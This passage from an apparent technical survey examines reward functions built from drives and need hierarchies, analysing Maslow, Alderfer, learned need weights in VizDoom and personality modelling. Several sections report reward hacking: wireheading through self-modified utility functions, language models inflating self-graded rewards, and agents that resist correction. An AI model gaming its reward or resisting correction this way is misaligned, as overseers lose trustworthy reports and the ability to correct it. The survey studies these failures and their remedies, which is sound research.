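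A second example is an agent that draws pictures by changing pixels. If rewarded only for empowerment, it might fill the picture with random-looking dots, which it controls perfectly. A reward for structure, meaning that one part of the picture helps to predict another, rules out the dots but would allow the same chequerboard every time. A reward for diversity across pictures rules out this repetition, and a small penalty for each action discourages the agent from flipping one pixel back and forth. Belikov adds the four terms in a weighted sum. He concedes that barcodes or repeated textures could still score highly, and that the agent might end up cycling through a limited set of pictures.

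Combining drives works only if they fail in different ways. Belikov thinks that all rewards based on information share a weakness, because the agent can settle on a single rich source of reward, such as a switch with many settings. Adding more rewards of the same type would not move it. He suggests changing the environment instead, so that every action uses energy and a tired agent's movements become weak and unreliable. Low energy would then reduce the agent's empowerment, giving it a reason to leave the switch and look for food without a separate reward for eating. He has proposed experiments with predators and prey to test this, but has not yet reported results.

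## Maslow's and Alderfer's needs as reward functions

In Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, some needs come first, and the others matter little until those are reasonably well met. A weighted sum of needs has no such priority, because a large enough gain in one need can make up for a loss in any other.

### Maslow's five needs

*A Theory of Human Motivation* (Maslow, 1943) lists five kinds of need: *physiological* needs such as food, *safety*, *love* (which includes friendship and a place in a group), *esteem* from oneself and others, and *self-actualization*, the desire to become everything one is capable of becoming. Someone who lacks two of these will want the more basic one more strongly. A starving man thinks only of food and imagines utopia as a place with plenty of it. Once he eats regularly, hunger stops motivating him and he is motivated by the need for safety, then by each later need in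 turn as the one before it is met.

Maslow thought that a need can appear before the previous one is fully met. To illustrate, he guessed that the average citizen is 85% satisfied in physiological needs, 70% in safety, 50% in love, 40% in esteem and 10% in self-actualization. He also thought that needs emerge gradually. If need A is 10% satisfied, need B "may not be visible at all". When A is 25% satisfied, B may have emerged by 5%, and when A is 75% satisfied, B may have emerged by 90%.

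Maslow listed many exceptions to his ordering of needs. Some people put esteem before love, and some artists create despite hunger. People who have never gone hungry may undervalue food, so a man might give up his job to keep his self-respect, starve for six months and then want the job back. Maslow also limited his claim to what people want, since they do not always act on their wants.

Curiosity fits awkwardly into this scheme. Maslow tentatively added a desire to know, and noted that people often pursue knowledge even when it puts them in great danger. But he also counted a preference for familiar things as part of the need for safety, so a novelty bonus would work against one of his five needs.

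### Alderfer's three needs

Clayton Alderfer revised Maslow's theory in a 1972 book. *The Development and Test of a Markov Chain Model* (Rauschenberger, 1978) quotes the book and tests the revised theory. Alderfer reduced the five needs to three. *Existence* covers physiological needs and material safety. *Relatedness* covers love, safety from hostile people and esteem from others. *Growth* covers self-actualization and esteem from one's own sense of achievement.

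Alderfer kept a hierarchy but did not require people to satisfy a lower need before a higher one becomes active, so several needs can motivate someone at once. Four of his propositions connect neighbouring needs:

- The more existence needs are satisfied, the more people desire relatedness.
- The more relatedness needs are satisfied, the more people desire growth.
- The less relatedness needs are satisfied, the more people desire existence.
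- The less growth needs are satisfied, the more people desire relatedness.

The last two have no counterpart in Maslow's theory. They imply that a lonely person may care more about pay, even if it is already good. Alderfer also separated *episodic* desires, which change with the situation, from *chronic* desires, which are fairly lasting features of a person. In a reward function, a chronic desire would be a drive weight that differs from agent to agent.

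### Four formulas for one robot

Consider a robot with three needs similar to Alderfer's: energy, company and skill. It can charge, visit people or practise, and each action raises the matching need's satisfaction by the same amount. Its reward is

reward = w₁ × change in energy + w₂ × change in company + w₃ × change in skill

The weights now depend on how satisfied the needs are. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the present satisfaction of energy, company and skill, from 0 to 1, so that 1 − s is the unmet part of a need. There are four ways to build the hierarchy:

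- Under *strict priority*, the robot chooses whatever is best for energy. Company only breaks ties, and skill only breaks the ties that remain.
- With a *gate*, a need has a weight of 1 − s if every need below it is at least 70% satisfied, and otherwise a weight of 0.
- With *soft weights*, w₁ = 1 − s₁, w₂ = f(s₁)(1 − s₂) and w₃ = f(s₁)f(s₂)(1 − s₃). The function f follows Maslow's figures for how a need emerges. It is 0 up to 10% satisfaction, 0.05 at 25%, 0.90 at 75% and 1 at 100%, with straight lines in between.
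- With a *frustration term*, w₁ = (1 − s₁) + ½(1 − s₂), w₂ = (1 − s₂) + ½(1 − s₃) and w₃ = 1 − s₃. No gate closes, and an unmet need adds half of its unmet part to the weight of the need below. (This version leaves out Alderfer's first two propositions, which would need a milder form of f that never reaches zero.)

If the robot maximizes only its immediate reward, it picks the action with the highest weight. The table shows the weights for energy, company and skill in brackets.

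| Energy, company, skill | Strict priority | Gate at 70% | Soft weights | Frustration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 20%, 10% | Charge | Charge (0.70, 0, 0) | Charge (0.70, 0.11, 0.00) | Visit (1.10, 1.25, 0.90) |
| 60%, 20%, 10% | Charge | Charge (0.40, 0, 0) | Visit (0.40, 0.52, 0.02) | Visit (0.80, 1.25, 0.90) |
| 80%, 20%, 10% | Charge | Visit (0.20, 0.80, 0) | Visit (0.20, 0.74, 0.03) | Visit (0.60, 1.25, 0.90) |
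| 80%, 60%, 10% | Charge | Visit (0.20, 0.40, 0) | Practise (0.20, 0.37, 0.53) | Practise (0.40, 0.85, 0.90) |

Under strict priority, the robot stays at the charger until its battery is full, then turns back as soon as it leaves because the battery starts to drain. A ranking therefore needs a level at which each need counts as met. The same is true of the animal in the previous section, which no choice of weights could make forage near its burrow. Ranking food above safety makes it hunt in the open, and the opposite ranking keeps it in the burrow. But if the rule is "safety of at least 4, then as much food as possible", the animal forages near the burrow.

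A gate supplies such a level, but the robot may then keep leaving the charger at 70% and returning at 69%. If a worn-out battery never charged above 65%, the robot would never leave the charger. With soft weights, company would still count for 73% of its full weight at 65% charge.

The frustration term matters most when the robot can't satisfy a higher need. If energy is at 80%, company at 20% and skill at 60%, and there is nobody to visit, the robot charges, because energy has a weight of 0.60 and skill 0.40. Without the term, energy's weight would be only 0.20, so the robot would practise. With the term, energy would have a weight of 0.40 even at full battery, so a robot that lacks company can keep charging when it doesn't need to, much as a constant bonus for tasty food makes an agent overeat. Alderfer likewise held that a satisfied need can keep motivating people as a substitute for a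 frustrated one.

### A loop that earns reward for nothing

When weights change with satisfaction, an agent that plans ahead can gain reward by repeating a loop that leaves its needs where they started. Suppose the robot with soft weights has 80% energy and raises its company from 20% to 60%, which earns 0.22 when added up over many small steps. It then lets its battery run down to 20%. Company now has almost no weight, so letting it fall back to 20% loses only 0.01. Recharging to 80% earns back exactly what running down the battery lost, so each loop earns 0.21. The frustration term allows a similar loop, in which the robot charges while lonely and runs down its battery while in company.

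The remedy is to pay for the rise in a single score that depends only on the present levels, such as

score = s₁ + f(s₁)s₂ + f(s₁)f(s₂)s₃

The rewards around any loop then add up to zero if the agent does not discount. The score should measure satisfaction rather than unmet needs. If the designer instead rewarded reductions in the total drive (1 − s₁)² + f(s₁)(1 − s₂)², charging from 20% to 80% with company at 20% would give a reward of only about 0.03, because the robot would be less hungry but its need for company would have become active.

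### A needs hierarchy for robots

Qin Yang and Ramviyas Parasuraman proposed an *agent needs hierarchy* in 2020 for teams of robots, for example in search and rescue. Yang (2023), in *Hierarchical Needs-driven Agent Learning Systems*, describes its five levels. Safety comes first and covers features such as collision detection that protect the robot, people and other robots. Above it are basic needs (energy and communication), capability (such as computing power and working parts), teaming (what the robot contributes to its team) and learning. The first two levels are

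safety needs = Σ Sᵢ × P(Sᵢ | X, T)

basic needs = Σ Bᵢ × P(Bᵢ | X, T, safety needs)

where Sᵢ and Bᵢ are the values of individual features, P is a probability, X is what the robot perceives and hears from others, and T is its task. If two safety features have values of 10 and 5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the safety needs come to 9 + 4 = 13. Each higher level depends in the same way on the one below.

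Yang writes that a robot must satisfy each level of needs before considering the next, but the equations don't enforce this. They contain no threshold, so a probability that depends on the safety needs can still be high when safety is poor. They also put the five levels in a set without combining them into one number, so a designer would need another rule to turn them into a reward.

The learning algorithm in the same paper splits a robot's policy into smaller ones, for instance for different joints. Its objective contains an ordinary task reward and a bonus for varied actions, but none of the five needs. Yang credits the split with faster learning, and the paper includes no experiment with and without the hierarchy. (The next section covers Yang's later work on agents that learn the weights of their needs.)

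### Learned levels on a pendulum

Moyo (2024), in *Creating Hierarchical Dispositions of Needs in an Agent*, has a second neural network produce the levels. It receives the same observations as the agent and outputs three signals, r₁, r₂ and r₃, which change the agent's reward. If R is the task's own reward, Moyo's formula works out as

reward = R × (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + r₁r₂r₃)

The signals gate each other, so r₂ and r₃ have no effect if r₁ is zero. With R = 10 and all three signals at 0.5, the reward is 18.75. The signals have no fixed meaning such as hunger or safety, because the second network learns them from the task reward.

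Moyo tested the method on Pendulum, a standard task in which the agent applies a turning force to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. Over five training runs, the agent learned faster and more steadily than the same algorithm without the signals, and earned higher rewards. In another run, Moyo added the signals to a different agent, and its average score rose from −154.9 to −125.0.

These results don't show that the hierarchy helped, because Moyo reports no comparison with a formula that simply adds the signals, R × (1 + r₁ + r₂ + r₃). Rewards on this task are also never positive, so stronger signals lower the agent's reward. With R = −10, for example, three signals of 0.5 give −18.75. Nothing in the formula prevents the bracket from becoming negative, and the agent would then get more reward for doing the task badly. Pendulum has a single objective, so it cannot show whether the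 method balances competing needs.

### Maslow's gridworld

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) gives an agent Maslow's five needs in a simulated world of eight by eight cells. Each need has a level from 0 to 100 and loses 1 per step. Some cells satisfy one of the needs, normally adding 7 per step. The agent goes to the most attractive cell it knows for the lowest unmet need in the hierarchy. It stays until that need is full or a need lower in the hierarchy reaches zero. The wide gap between full and zero keeps the agent from hovering around a single threshold.

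Lehman wrote the agent's policy by hand to study the effects of its surroundings, so the agent doesn't learn or receive rewards. In some worlds he added cells that look more attractive than the others but satisfy the need for belonging more slowly, as a stand-in for social media designed to hold people's attention. Over 40 runs, these cells reduced the average number of needs the agent met.

The hierarchy contributes to this outcome. At a normal cell, an empty need gains a net 6 per step and fills in 17 steps. At a slow cell, which works at a quarter of the normal rate, it gains a net 0.75 per step and would take 133 steps to fill. A full physiological need runs out after 100 steps, so the agent has to leave before belonging is full, and it does not move on to esteem. An agent with soft weights might instead leave belonging half full and look for esteem. An agent that learned from its rewards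 might also discover that the attractive cells work slowly.

Lehman then used an evolutionary algorithm to design the cells in the world that serve belonging. When the algorithm maximised the time the agent spent at these cells, it produced many attractive but slow ones, and the agent's average score for needs met was 2.38. When it maximised the needs met, the score was 3.40. In a third version, a language model read a log of the agent's activities and judged whether the agent was growing. Maximising that judgment gave a score of 3.60.

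The experiments show how maximising attention can leave needs unmet, but they do not test Maslow's order, because every agent followed it. Lehman says that his argument does not require the hierarchy to be literally true.

### Do people's needs follow this order?

Maslow based his theory mainly on clinical experience and described it as a framework for future research. Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed that research in 1976. As Rauschenberger quotes them, they found "no clear evidence" that needs fall into five categories or form a special hierarchy.

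Many of the studies were poor tests of Maslow's theory. Only one of the six questionnaires reviewed was designed to cover all five needs. Other studies asked people to rank the needs, but the theory doesn't predict one ranking for everyone, since a hungry person and a lonely one should put different needs first.

Alderfer's own tests also gave his theory little support. Of 28 correlations between satisfaction of existence needs and desire for relatedness, nine were statistically significant, all in the wrong direction. The theory also predicted that unsatisfied relatedness needs strengthen the desire to meet existence needs, and here nine of 28 correlations were significant, all in the right direction. For frustrated growth needs, only three of 14 correlations supported the theory.

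Alderfer therefore dropped two of the four propositions and restricted the others. In his revised version, frustrated relatedness strengthens the desire for existence only if both needs are poorly satisfied, and frustrated growth does not strengthen the desire for relatedness. The robot in the first row of the table would then charge instead of visiting people, because the weight for company would fall from 1.25 to 0.80.

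Rauschenberger asked 547 high school graduates in the American Midwest the same questions three times, ten months apart, about how important things such as pay, trust between colleagues and new skills were in the job they hoped to get. He compared their needs in pairs and sorted people into three states: lower need stronger, about equal, and higher need stronger. In his version of Maslow's theory, people never move back down, so everyone ends up in the highest state. To illustrate Alderfer's theory, he used a 30% chance of moving up one state and a 10% chance of moving down one. In the long run, this puts 52% of people in the highest state, 28% in the middle and 20% in the lowest.

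Neither pattern appeared. People's states had changed no more after twenty months than after ten, which suggests that most of the apparent changes were measurement errors. People who rated one need as important also tended to rate the others highly (average correlation 0.53), whereas Rauschenberger argued that Maslow's theory predicts negative correlations. He concluded that the data disconfirmed both theories.

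That conclusion is too strong. Only 14% of the people Rauschenberger first contacted answered all three times, and most of those who did came from fairly well-off families. Maslow expected people to take most of their lives to move through the hierarchy, so twenty months may be too short to see movement. Some people also rate everything highly, as Rauschenberger himself assumes when explaining other patterns in the data, and this would produce positive correlations whatever their needs.

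In 2011, Louis Tay and Ed Diener published a much larger study, using Gallup World Poll surveys from 123 countries. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, Diener called Maslow's theory "largely correct" because, in cultures all over the world, people whose needs were met were happier. But people could report good relationships and self-actualization even when their basic and safety needs were not completely met. This contradicts the idea that each need must be fully met before the next can be, but not Maslow's own account, in which everyone's needs are partly met at once.

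Another result is harder to reconcile with the hierarchy. Diener said in a University of Illinois account that the order in which people meet their needs has "little bearing" on how much each contributes to life satisfaction. If lower needs gated higher ones, friendship would add nothing for a hungry person, whereas in a weighted sum it could still contribute. The surveys therefore favour a sum as a description of life satisfaction, but they are less informative about motivation, because what makes people satisfied may differ from what they want most at a given moment.

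### What an engineer needs to know

Maslow's idea of ranking needs can be useful in robot design even if he was wrong about people. A household robot can't do any housework with an empty battery, so it makes sense to give charging priority when the battery is low. Yang and Parasuraman put safety before energy, reversing Maslow's first two levels. This makes sense because someone can recharge a stranded robot but may not be able to undo an injury. With Maslow's order and the soft weights above, safety would get only about 3% of its full weight at 20% battery, so the robot might rush past people to reach its charger.

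Engineers need evidence from comparing agents that have the same needs and learning algorithm, but where some use a hierarchy and others use a tuned weighted sum. The tests should include cases where a low-level need can't be met, because an agent that must satisfy lower needs first would then never pursue the higher ones.

A simulation of people that uses a gate would predict that those short of food or money lose interest in friendship and respect, but the surveys give little reason to expect this outside extreme deprivation. Soft weights or Alderfer's overlapping needs are safer starting points, though their parameters would have to come from data on what people choose, since Maslow's percentages were only illustrations. The same caution applies to the language-model agents, covered in a later section, that receive Maslow's needs in their instructions.

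## Letting the agent learn the weights of its needs

In the previous section, a designer's formula set the weights of the robot's needs. In Qin Yang's *innate-values-driven reinforcement learning*, the agent sets them itself. *Rationality based Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2024) cites Maslow's and Alderfer's theories of how different kinds of motivation combine, but the method's reward contains no rule that puts one need before another.

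### Choosing weights and actions together

At each step, the agent picks an action and a weight for each need. The action affects the needs, for instance by lowering health or using up ammunition. Yang calls these effects *utilities*. The reward is their weighted sum, and in the experiments the weights add up to 1. Yang gives the example of two robots with opposite weights that receive the same repair. If one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.1, a repair with a safety utility of 1 adds 0.6 to the first robot's reward and 0.1 to the second's.

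An ordinary learner estimates the value of each action in each state. Yang's agent estimates a value for each combination of state s, weights w and action a:

Q(s, w, a) = E[reward + γ × max Q(s′, w′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all the weights and actions the agent could pick there. The agent therefore values its future as if it will always pick the weights that bring the most reward.

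Yang built two versions. IV-DQN extends the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates these values with a neural network. IV-DQN usually picks the weights and action with the highest estimate and sometimes picks both at random. IV-A2C extends advantage actor-critic (A2C) and has three networks. A policy network picks the action, a needs network picks the weights, and a third network estimates the expected utilities. When a step turns out better than expected, training makes both that action and those weights more likely.

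### A hero and a spy

Yang tested both versions in VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game Doom. The agents had four utilities: health, ammunition, the environment's reward and the number of enemies killed. Each utility's weight started at 0.25 and stayed there in the standard algorithms used for comparison.

| Scenario | Task | IV-A2C's weights after training |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the Center | Survive in the middle of a ring of monsters | Kills about 1, the rest about 0 |
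| Defend the Line | Survive against monsters on the opposite side | Kills about 1, the rest about 0 |
| Arena | Survive among various enemies on an open map | Similar to the two Defend scenarios |
| Deadly Corridor | Get past six monsters to a green vest | Environment reward about 0.6, kills about 0.4 |

Yang reports that the new agents scored higher on average than the standard ones, and that IV-A2C was more stable than IV-DQN. Yang compares the agents that valued only kills to a fearless hero in battle, and the corridor agent to a military spy. In the two Defend scenarios, IV-DQN's weights did not separate in this way.

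### Why one need takes all the weight

The agent's weights change its reward but don't affect the game, since a monster's shot does the same damage whatever the agent values. The best weights at any step are therefore those that give the highest reward for that step. A weighted average can't be higher than its largest item, so the agent gets the most reward by putting all the weight on the need with the highest expected utility.

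Suppose an injured agent can either fetch a health kit or stand and shoot a monster, with these utilities:

| Action | Health | Ammunition | Environment | Kills | Reward with equal weights | Reward with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the kit | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.6 (all on health) |
| Shoot | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 (all on kills) |

With equal weights, fetching the kit has the higher immediate reward. An agent that picks its own weights gets more reward by shooting, because it can give its injury no weight. Injuries then matter only if they reduce later rewards, for example by killing the agent.

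Gradual learning leads to the same result. Suppose the needs network uses the softmax function, a common way to produce positive weights that add up to 1. Training then raises a weight in proportion to

weight × (its utility − the weighted average of all utilities)

With equal weights, the average when the agent shoots is 0.125. The figure for kills is 0.25 × 0.875 = 0.22, and the figures for the other three needs are negative. The average rises with the weight on kills, but reaches 1 only when kills have all the weight.

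So an agent that can choose what to value gains most by valuing whatever is easiest to get. Units matter, as they do with fixed weights. For example, an agent might get a reward of 0.1 for each step it survives and kill a monster every 20 steps. If it has to keep the same weights throughout, it should value survival when a kill counts as 1, but kills when a kill counts as 10.

The argument applies to the best weights, which a learner may not find. IV-DQN has the same objective as IV-A2C, so its weights probably did not separate because it had not learned to exploit its choice of weights. Yang also found that poorly chosen utilities made both the rewards and the weights swing widely during training.

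### The mixed weights in the corridor

The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in Deadly Corridor look like a counterexample, since a mixture should never beat the best single need. But the agent can pick new weights at every step, and the reported weights may be averages. Suppose that on six of every ten steps the agent moves towards the vest, with an environment reward of 1, and on the other four it kills a monster, also for 1. It could then earn:

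| Weights | Reward over ten steps |
|---|---|
| All on the goal when moving, all on kills when shooting | 10 |
| Always all on the goal | 6 |
| Always 0.6 on the goal and 0.4 on kills | 5.2 |

Switching gives the highest reward, and its average weights are exactly 0.6 and 0.4, but an agent that switches would never balance its two needs at any one moment. If the weights instead stayed at 0.6 and 0.4, training may have stopped early, or a bonus for varied choices, which designers often add to A2C, may have kept the weights away from 0 and 1. A record of the weights at each step would distinguish these cases.

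The scenario's reward helps explain why the agent gave the goal any weight. According to *Player-1* (2026), which uses the same scenario, the environment rewards moving forward along the corridor, adds 1,000 points for reaching the armour and deducts 100 for dying. If Yang used the same rules, the environment reward was large and easy to collect, unlike in the survival scenarios, where Yang describes it as a reward for time spent alive.

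Yang also writes that the innate value system builds different personalities. The project's code page, is3rlab's *Innate-Values-driven RL Based Cognitive Modeling*, adds that the "Individual is the product of their own environment". The experiments fit that remark better than the idea of personality as a lasting difference between individuals, because the hero and the spy came from the same algorithm trained on different maps. Learned weights may even erase individual differences. If the two robots with opposite weights could choose new ones, the same task would reward them for making the same choice.

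### Did the agents play better?

A score computed with an agent's own weights cannot show that the agent plays better, because changing the weights can raise the score without changing what the agent does. In the health-kit example, an agent that shoots earns 0.125 with equal weights and 1 with all the weight on kills.

If the scores don't depend on the weights, as with a plain count of kills, they do measure performance. But the standard algorithms still had a different task, since they learned from all four utilities equally while IV-A2C came to learn almost entirely from kills. A fairer comparison would include a standard A2C agent with its weights fixed from the start at IV-A2C's final values. If that agent did as well, the benefit would come from the final weights, and a designer could get it by trying a few settings.

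Valuing only kills does not always produce more of them. Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, built a Doom agent that predicts how each action will change its ammunition, health and kills over the next 32 steps. It picks the action with the best weighted sum, using weights that come from outside. They tested it in a maze where it could collect health kits and ammunition, and counted kills at the end of each episode:

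| Weights on ammunition, health and kills in training | Kills with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 | Kills with weights of 0, 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5, 0.5 and 1 | 33.6 | 11.5 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 31.5 | 20.6 |
| Random, between −1 and 1 | 28.9 | 24.6 |

The large gap in the top row may be partly due to a lack of practice with the new weights, but the agents that trained with random weights also killed fewer monsters when they valued only kills. Health and ammunition make later kills possible, and an agent that looks only 32 steps ahead will neglect them unless they have their own weights. Yang's agents count rewards further into the future, so they may need such weights less. The result still shows why learned weights need testing against a fixed measure.

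### Weights as probabilities

Yang justifies the weighted sum by comparing it to *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Like probabilities, the weights are positive and add up to 1, but they don't measure how likely an outcome is. A weight of 0.25 on health, for example, doesn't mean that the agent has a 25% chance of being injured. The outcomes in an expected utility are also alternatives, whereas the agent gets the four utilities in VizDoom together, since one shot can use up ammunition and kill a monster.

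An agent also isn't free to choose probabilities. Someone who bets on heads and then picks the probability of heads that maximises their expected winnings will pick 1, but this doesn't change the coin's actual chance of landing heads. Yang's agent makes an equivalent choice when it gives kills a weight of 1.

The weights would be real probabilities if the program used them to draw one need at random at each step and rewarded the agent only for that need. The average reward would then equal the weighted sum. But this is only another way of rewarding the agent, and it doesn't explain why the agent should set the probabilities.

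### Teams in StarCraft

*Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Multi-Agent Cognitive Modeling* (Yang, 2024) extends the model to teams in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each unit has its own weights and estimate of how well things are going. IVDAC-sum adds these estimates to get a value for the team. IVDAC-mix combines them with a neural network, constrained so that raising one unit's estimate never lowers the team's value.

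Yang tested both versions on three maps. On the first, where seven Zealots fight 32 Banelings at close range, IVDAC-mix won the largest share of battles. On the second, each side has three Marines, and on the third, each side has two Stalkers and three Zealots. Both versions also did better than the other methods on these two maps, but only slightly on the Marine map.

The share of battles won does not depend on what the units value, so it is a better measure than a weighted reward. It still doesn't isolate the effect of learned weights. Yang's versions build on an existing team method called VDAC, which is not among the rivals named in the results (COMA, VDN and IAL), so some or all of the advantage could come from VDAC. Yang also does not report the units' weights, so readers can't tell whether they collapsed onto one need. According to the paper, performance is sensitive to how the designer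 defines the utilities.

### Taking the choice away from the agent

The problem also arises when an agent can change more than its weights. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study agents that can rewrite their *utility function*, the rule that scores what happens to them, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They call an agent *hedonistic* if it judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. They prove that such an agent does best by adopting a function that gives everything the top score. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it do this, and playing well no longer raises its score. Yang's agent is a limited version because it can choose only among mixtures of the existing utilities.

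Africa and Ting (2025) found in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that trained models exploit a similar choice. They had language models summarise news articles and grade their own summaries. When the grade was also the reward, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

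Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent has no incentive to make harmful changes if it foresees their effects and judges the future by its present utility function. In the health-kit example, an agent with equal weights would foresee that valuing only kills would make it shoot. Shooting earns less than fetching the kit under its present weights, so it would keep them. In Yang's model, however, this solution would make the weights nearly permanent, and Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent would also resist its designers' corrections.

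Weights can still change if a fixed formula derives them from the agent's internal state, like the soft weights in the previous section. A wounded agent would then have to value health until it recovered. (The designer would still have to rule out loops that earn reward for nothing.)

This works only if the agent can't easily alter its internal state directly. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. The needs grew over time, and the reward was the fall in the sum of their squares. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents solved a version of the DoorKey task in 71 of 80 runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it.

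Under this reward, unlike under Yang's objective, an agent does not earn more by giving up on the task. Each need starts at 0.5, so an agent can earn at most 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 from its needs in an episode. In the layouts Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and solving the task, but the agents rarely learned to do this. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

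Another fix is to let the weights change but judge them by an outside measure. Ellefsen and Torresen (2019), in *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks*, did this with the Doom agent of Dosovitskiy and Koltun. They added a small network that takes the agent's ammunition, health and kills as input and sets the three weights, each between −1 and 1. An evolutionary algorithm kept the networks whose agents performed best in the game and randomly altered them. Because the score came from performance in the game, a network could not improve it just by giving more weight to something easier.

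In the original maze, the evolved weights did no better than fixed weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Ellefsen and Torresen then made the monsters tougher, started the agent with little health and no ammunition, and deducted 100 points for dying. In this harder version, the evolved weights beat both the fixed weights and a hand-written rule that switched the agent from attacking to seeking health when its health fell below 50%. During evolution, the weights shifted towards health and away from killing. The best network also made the agent collect ammunition when it had little and attack once it had more.

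After the researchers removed all ammunition from the maze, the best network gave a high weight to health alone when the agent was badly hurt. At other times it also gave a high weight to ammunition. Ellefsen and Torresen suspect that looking for ammunition kept the agent moving and so out of danger. This agent did better than one with fixed weights of 1, 1 and −1, which also sought health and ammunition and avoided fights.

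## Personality from weights set by a designer

In the models below, a designer gives each agent a fixed profile of drive weights, whereas Yang's agents chose their own. The claim is that agents with the same needs and learning algorithm will have different personalities if their profiles differ. Kolonin and Krykov (2026), in *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, similarly suggest that people may differ in how they prioritize their needs.

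Several profiles can be equally sensible when needs conflict. If a worker can gain speed only by losing accuracy, no single balance is best for every purpose. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, note that animals often differ along such trade-offs. Studies of reinforcement learning usually report only the best agent or the average, which hides any such differences.

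### When differences deserve the name

*Repeatability and consistency of individual behaviour*, a study of harvest mice, defines animal personality as differences between individuals that are consistent through time and across situations. Biologists measure consistency over time by *repeatability*, for which *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation* gives the formula

repeatability = variance among individuals / (variance among individuals + variance within individuals)

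Suppose a designer counts how many people each of several robots visits per day. If the robots' averages have a variance of 4, and each robot's daily count has a variance of 6 around its own average, the repeatability is 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4. Robots can therefore have personalities in this sense even when most of the variation in their behavior is from day to day. A repeatability of 0.4 is typical for animals. *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches* cites two meta-analyses with averages of about 0.4 and 0.48. For people, *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* found an average correlation of 0.56 between trait scores six years apart.

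Trained agents can meet this standard too easily because their policies no longer change once training stops. An agent's repeatability can therefore be close to 1 even if its weights had no influence on its habits. Agents with identical weights can also come to differ, as the next section explains. To attribute habits to the weights, a researcher has to train several agents separately on each profile and check that agents with the same profile resemble each other. Retesting them after further learning would show whether the differences last.

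The second requirement is consistency across tasks. A robot that seeks company more than other robots do in one building should also do so in a different building or game. The third requirement is that the differences form recognisable traits, so that an observer who doesn't know the weights can tell the agents apart and describe how they differ.

### The Big Five in MicroPsi

MicroPsi is a *cognitive architecture*, a program that models how a whole mind works. In *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, Bach (2012) describes its needs, which he calls *demands*. Some are physiological, such as food and water. The social demands include *affiliation*. Signs of acceptance satisfy it, and reproach frustrates it. The cognitive demands include *competence*, which rises when the agent succeeds and falls when it fails, and *certainty*, which rises when the agent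 identifies an object or when an expectation comes true.

Rewards and penalties follow changes in these demands, as in the drive-reduction theory. The designer can adjust four numbers for each demand:

- The *weight* is its importance compared with other equally urgent demands.
- The *gain* is the satisfaction from a good event.
- The *loss* is the penalty for a bad event.
- The *decay* is how fast the demand drifts away from its target on its own.

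For example, if a friendly word adds 4 points of affiliation, an agent that loses 1 point per step needs a friendly word every four steps. An agent that loses 0.25 points per step needs one only every 16 steps, so it can spend more time alone.

Bach maps these numbers to the Big Five, the five dimensions that many psychologists use to describe personality:

| Trait | Decay | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
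| Openness (interest in new ideas and situations) | High for competence and certainty | High for cognitive and possibly social demands | |
| Conscientiousness (planning, care with details) | Optionally high for competence and low for the rest | Low for competence and certainty | High for competence and certainty |
| Extraversion (interest in dealing with people) | High for affiliation | High for affiliation and competence | Low for affiliation and competence |
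| Agreeableness (friendliness, avoiding conflict) | High for affiliation and possibly competence | Low for competence | High for affiliation |
| Neuroticism (emotional instability) | High for competence and certainty | | High for competence and certainty |

None of these settings uses the weight. Gain and loss have a similar effect but apply separately to good and bad events. This lets Bach distinguish an agent that enjoys success from one that fears failure, which he could not do with a single weight.

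The mapping cannot represent some combinations of traits. A highly open agent needs a high gain for competence and certainty, while a highly conscientious one needs a low gain for both, so no agent can be fully open and fully conscientious. Extraversion and agreeableness also conflict, because one requires a low loss for affiliation and the other a high loss. These traits are separate dimensions in the Big Five, and a person can be both curious and organised.

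Bach reports no test of the mapping, so the table is a set of hypotheses. He mentions simple multi-agent simulations and plans for problem-solving tasks that would compare agents with people, but gives no results.

### Anxious students and a ring toss

In an experiment published in 1960, John Atkinson and George Litwin let students toss rings at a peg, ten times each, from any distance up to 15 feet. They had already measured each student's achievement motivation and test anxiety, which Atkinson understood as fear of failure. According to Macmillan's *Achievement Needs*, a textbook chapter, students had about an even chance of success from 8 to 10 feet. Students with high achievement motivation and low anxiety usually tossed from around this distance.

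Simpkins, Isbell and Marquez (2010), in *Deriving Behavior from Personality*, rebuilt the experiment with 49 simulated students. Each agent has one learner for achievement and one for anxiety. Both learn a value for tossing from each of 15 lines, a foot apart, and the agent combines them:

value of a line = w₁ × achievement value + w₂ × anxiety value

The weights average 1.5 for a high motive and 0.5 for a low one, and vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.5. The achievement learner's reward equals the distance in feet, so it is 15 at the 15-foot line. The anxiety learner's reward falls from 15 at the nearest line to 1 at the farthest.

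After training, each agent made ten tosses, and the researchers ran the whole simulation ten times. The table shows the percentage of the real students' tosses from each range, with the simulation's 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Achievement, anxiety | 1–7 feet | 8–12 feet | 13–15 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, low | 11 (4.0–11.4) | 82 (65.1–85.7) | 7 (8.8–25.0) |
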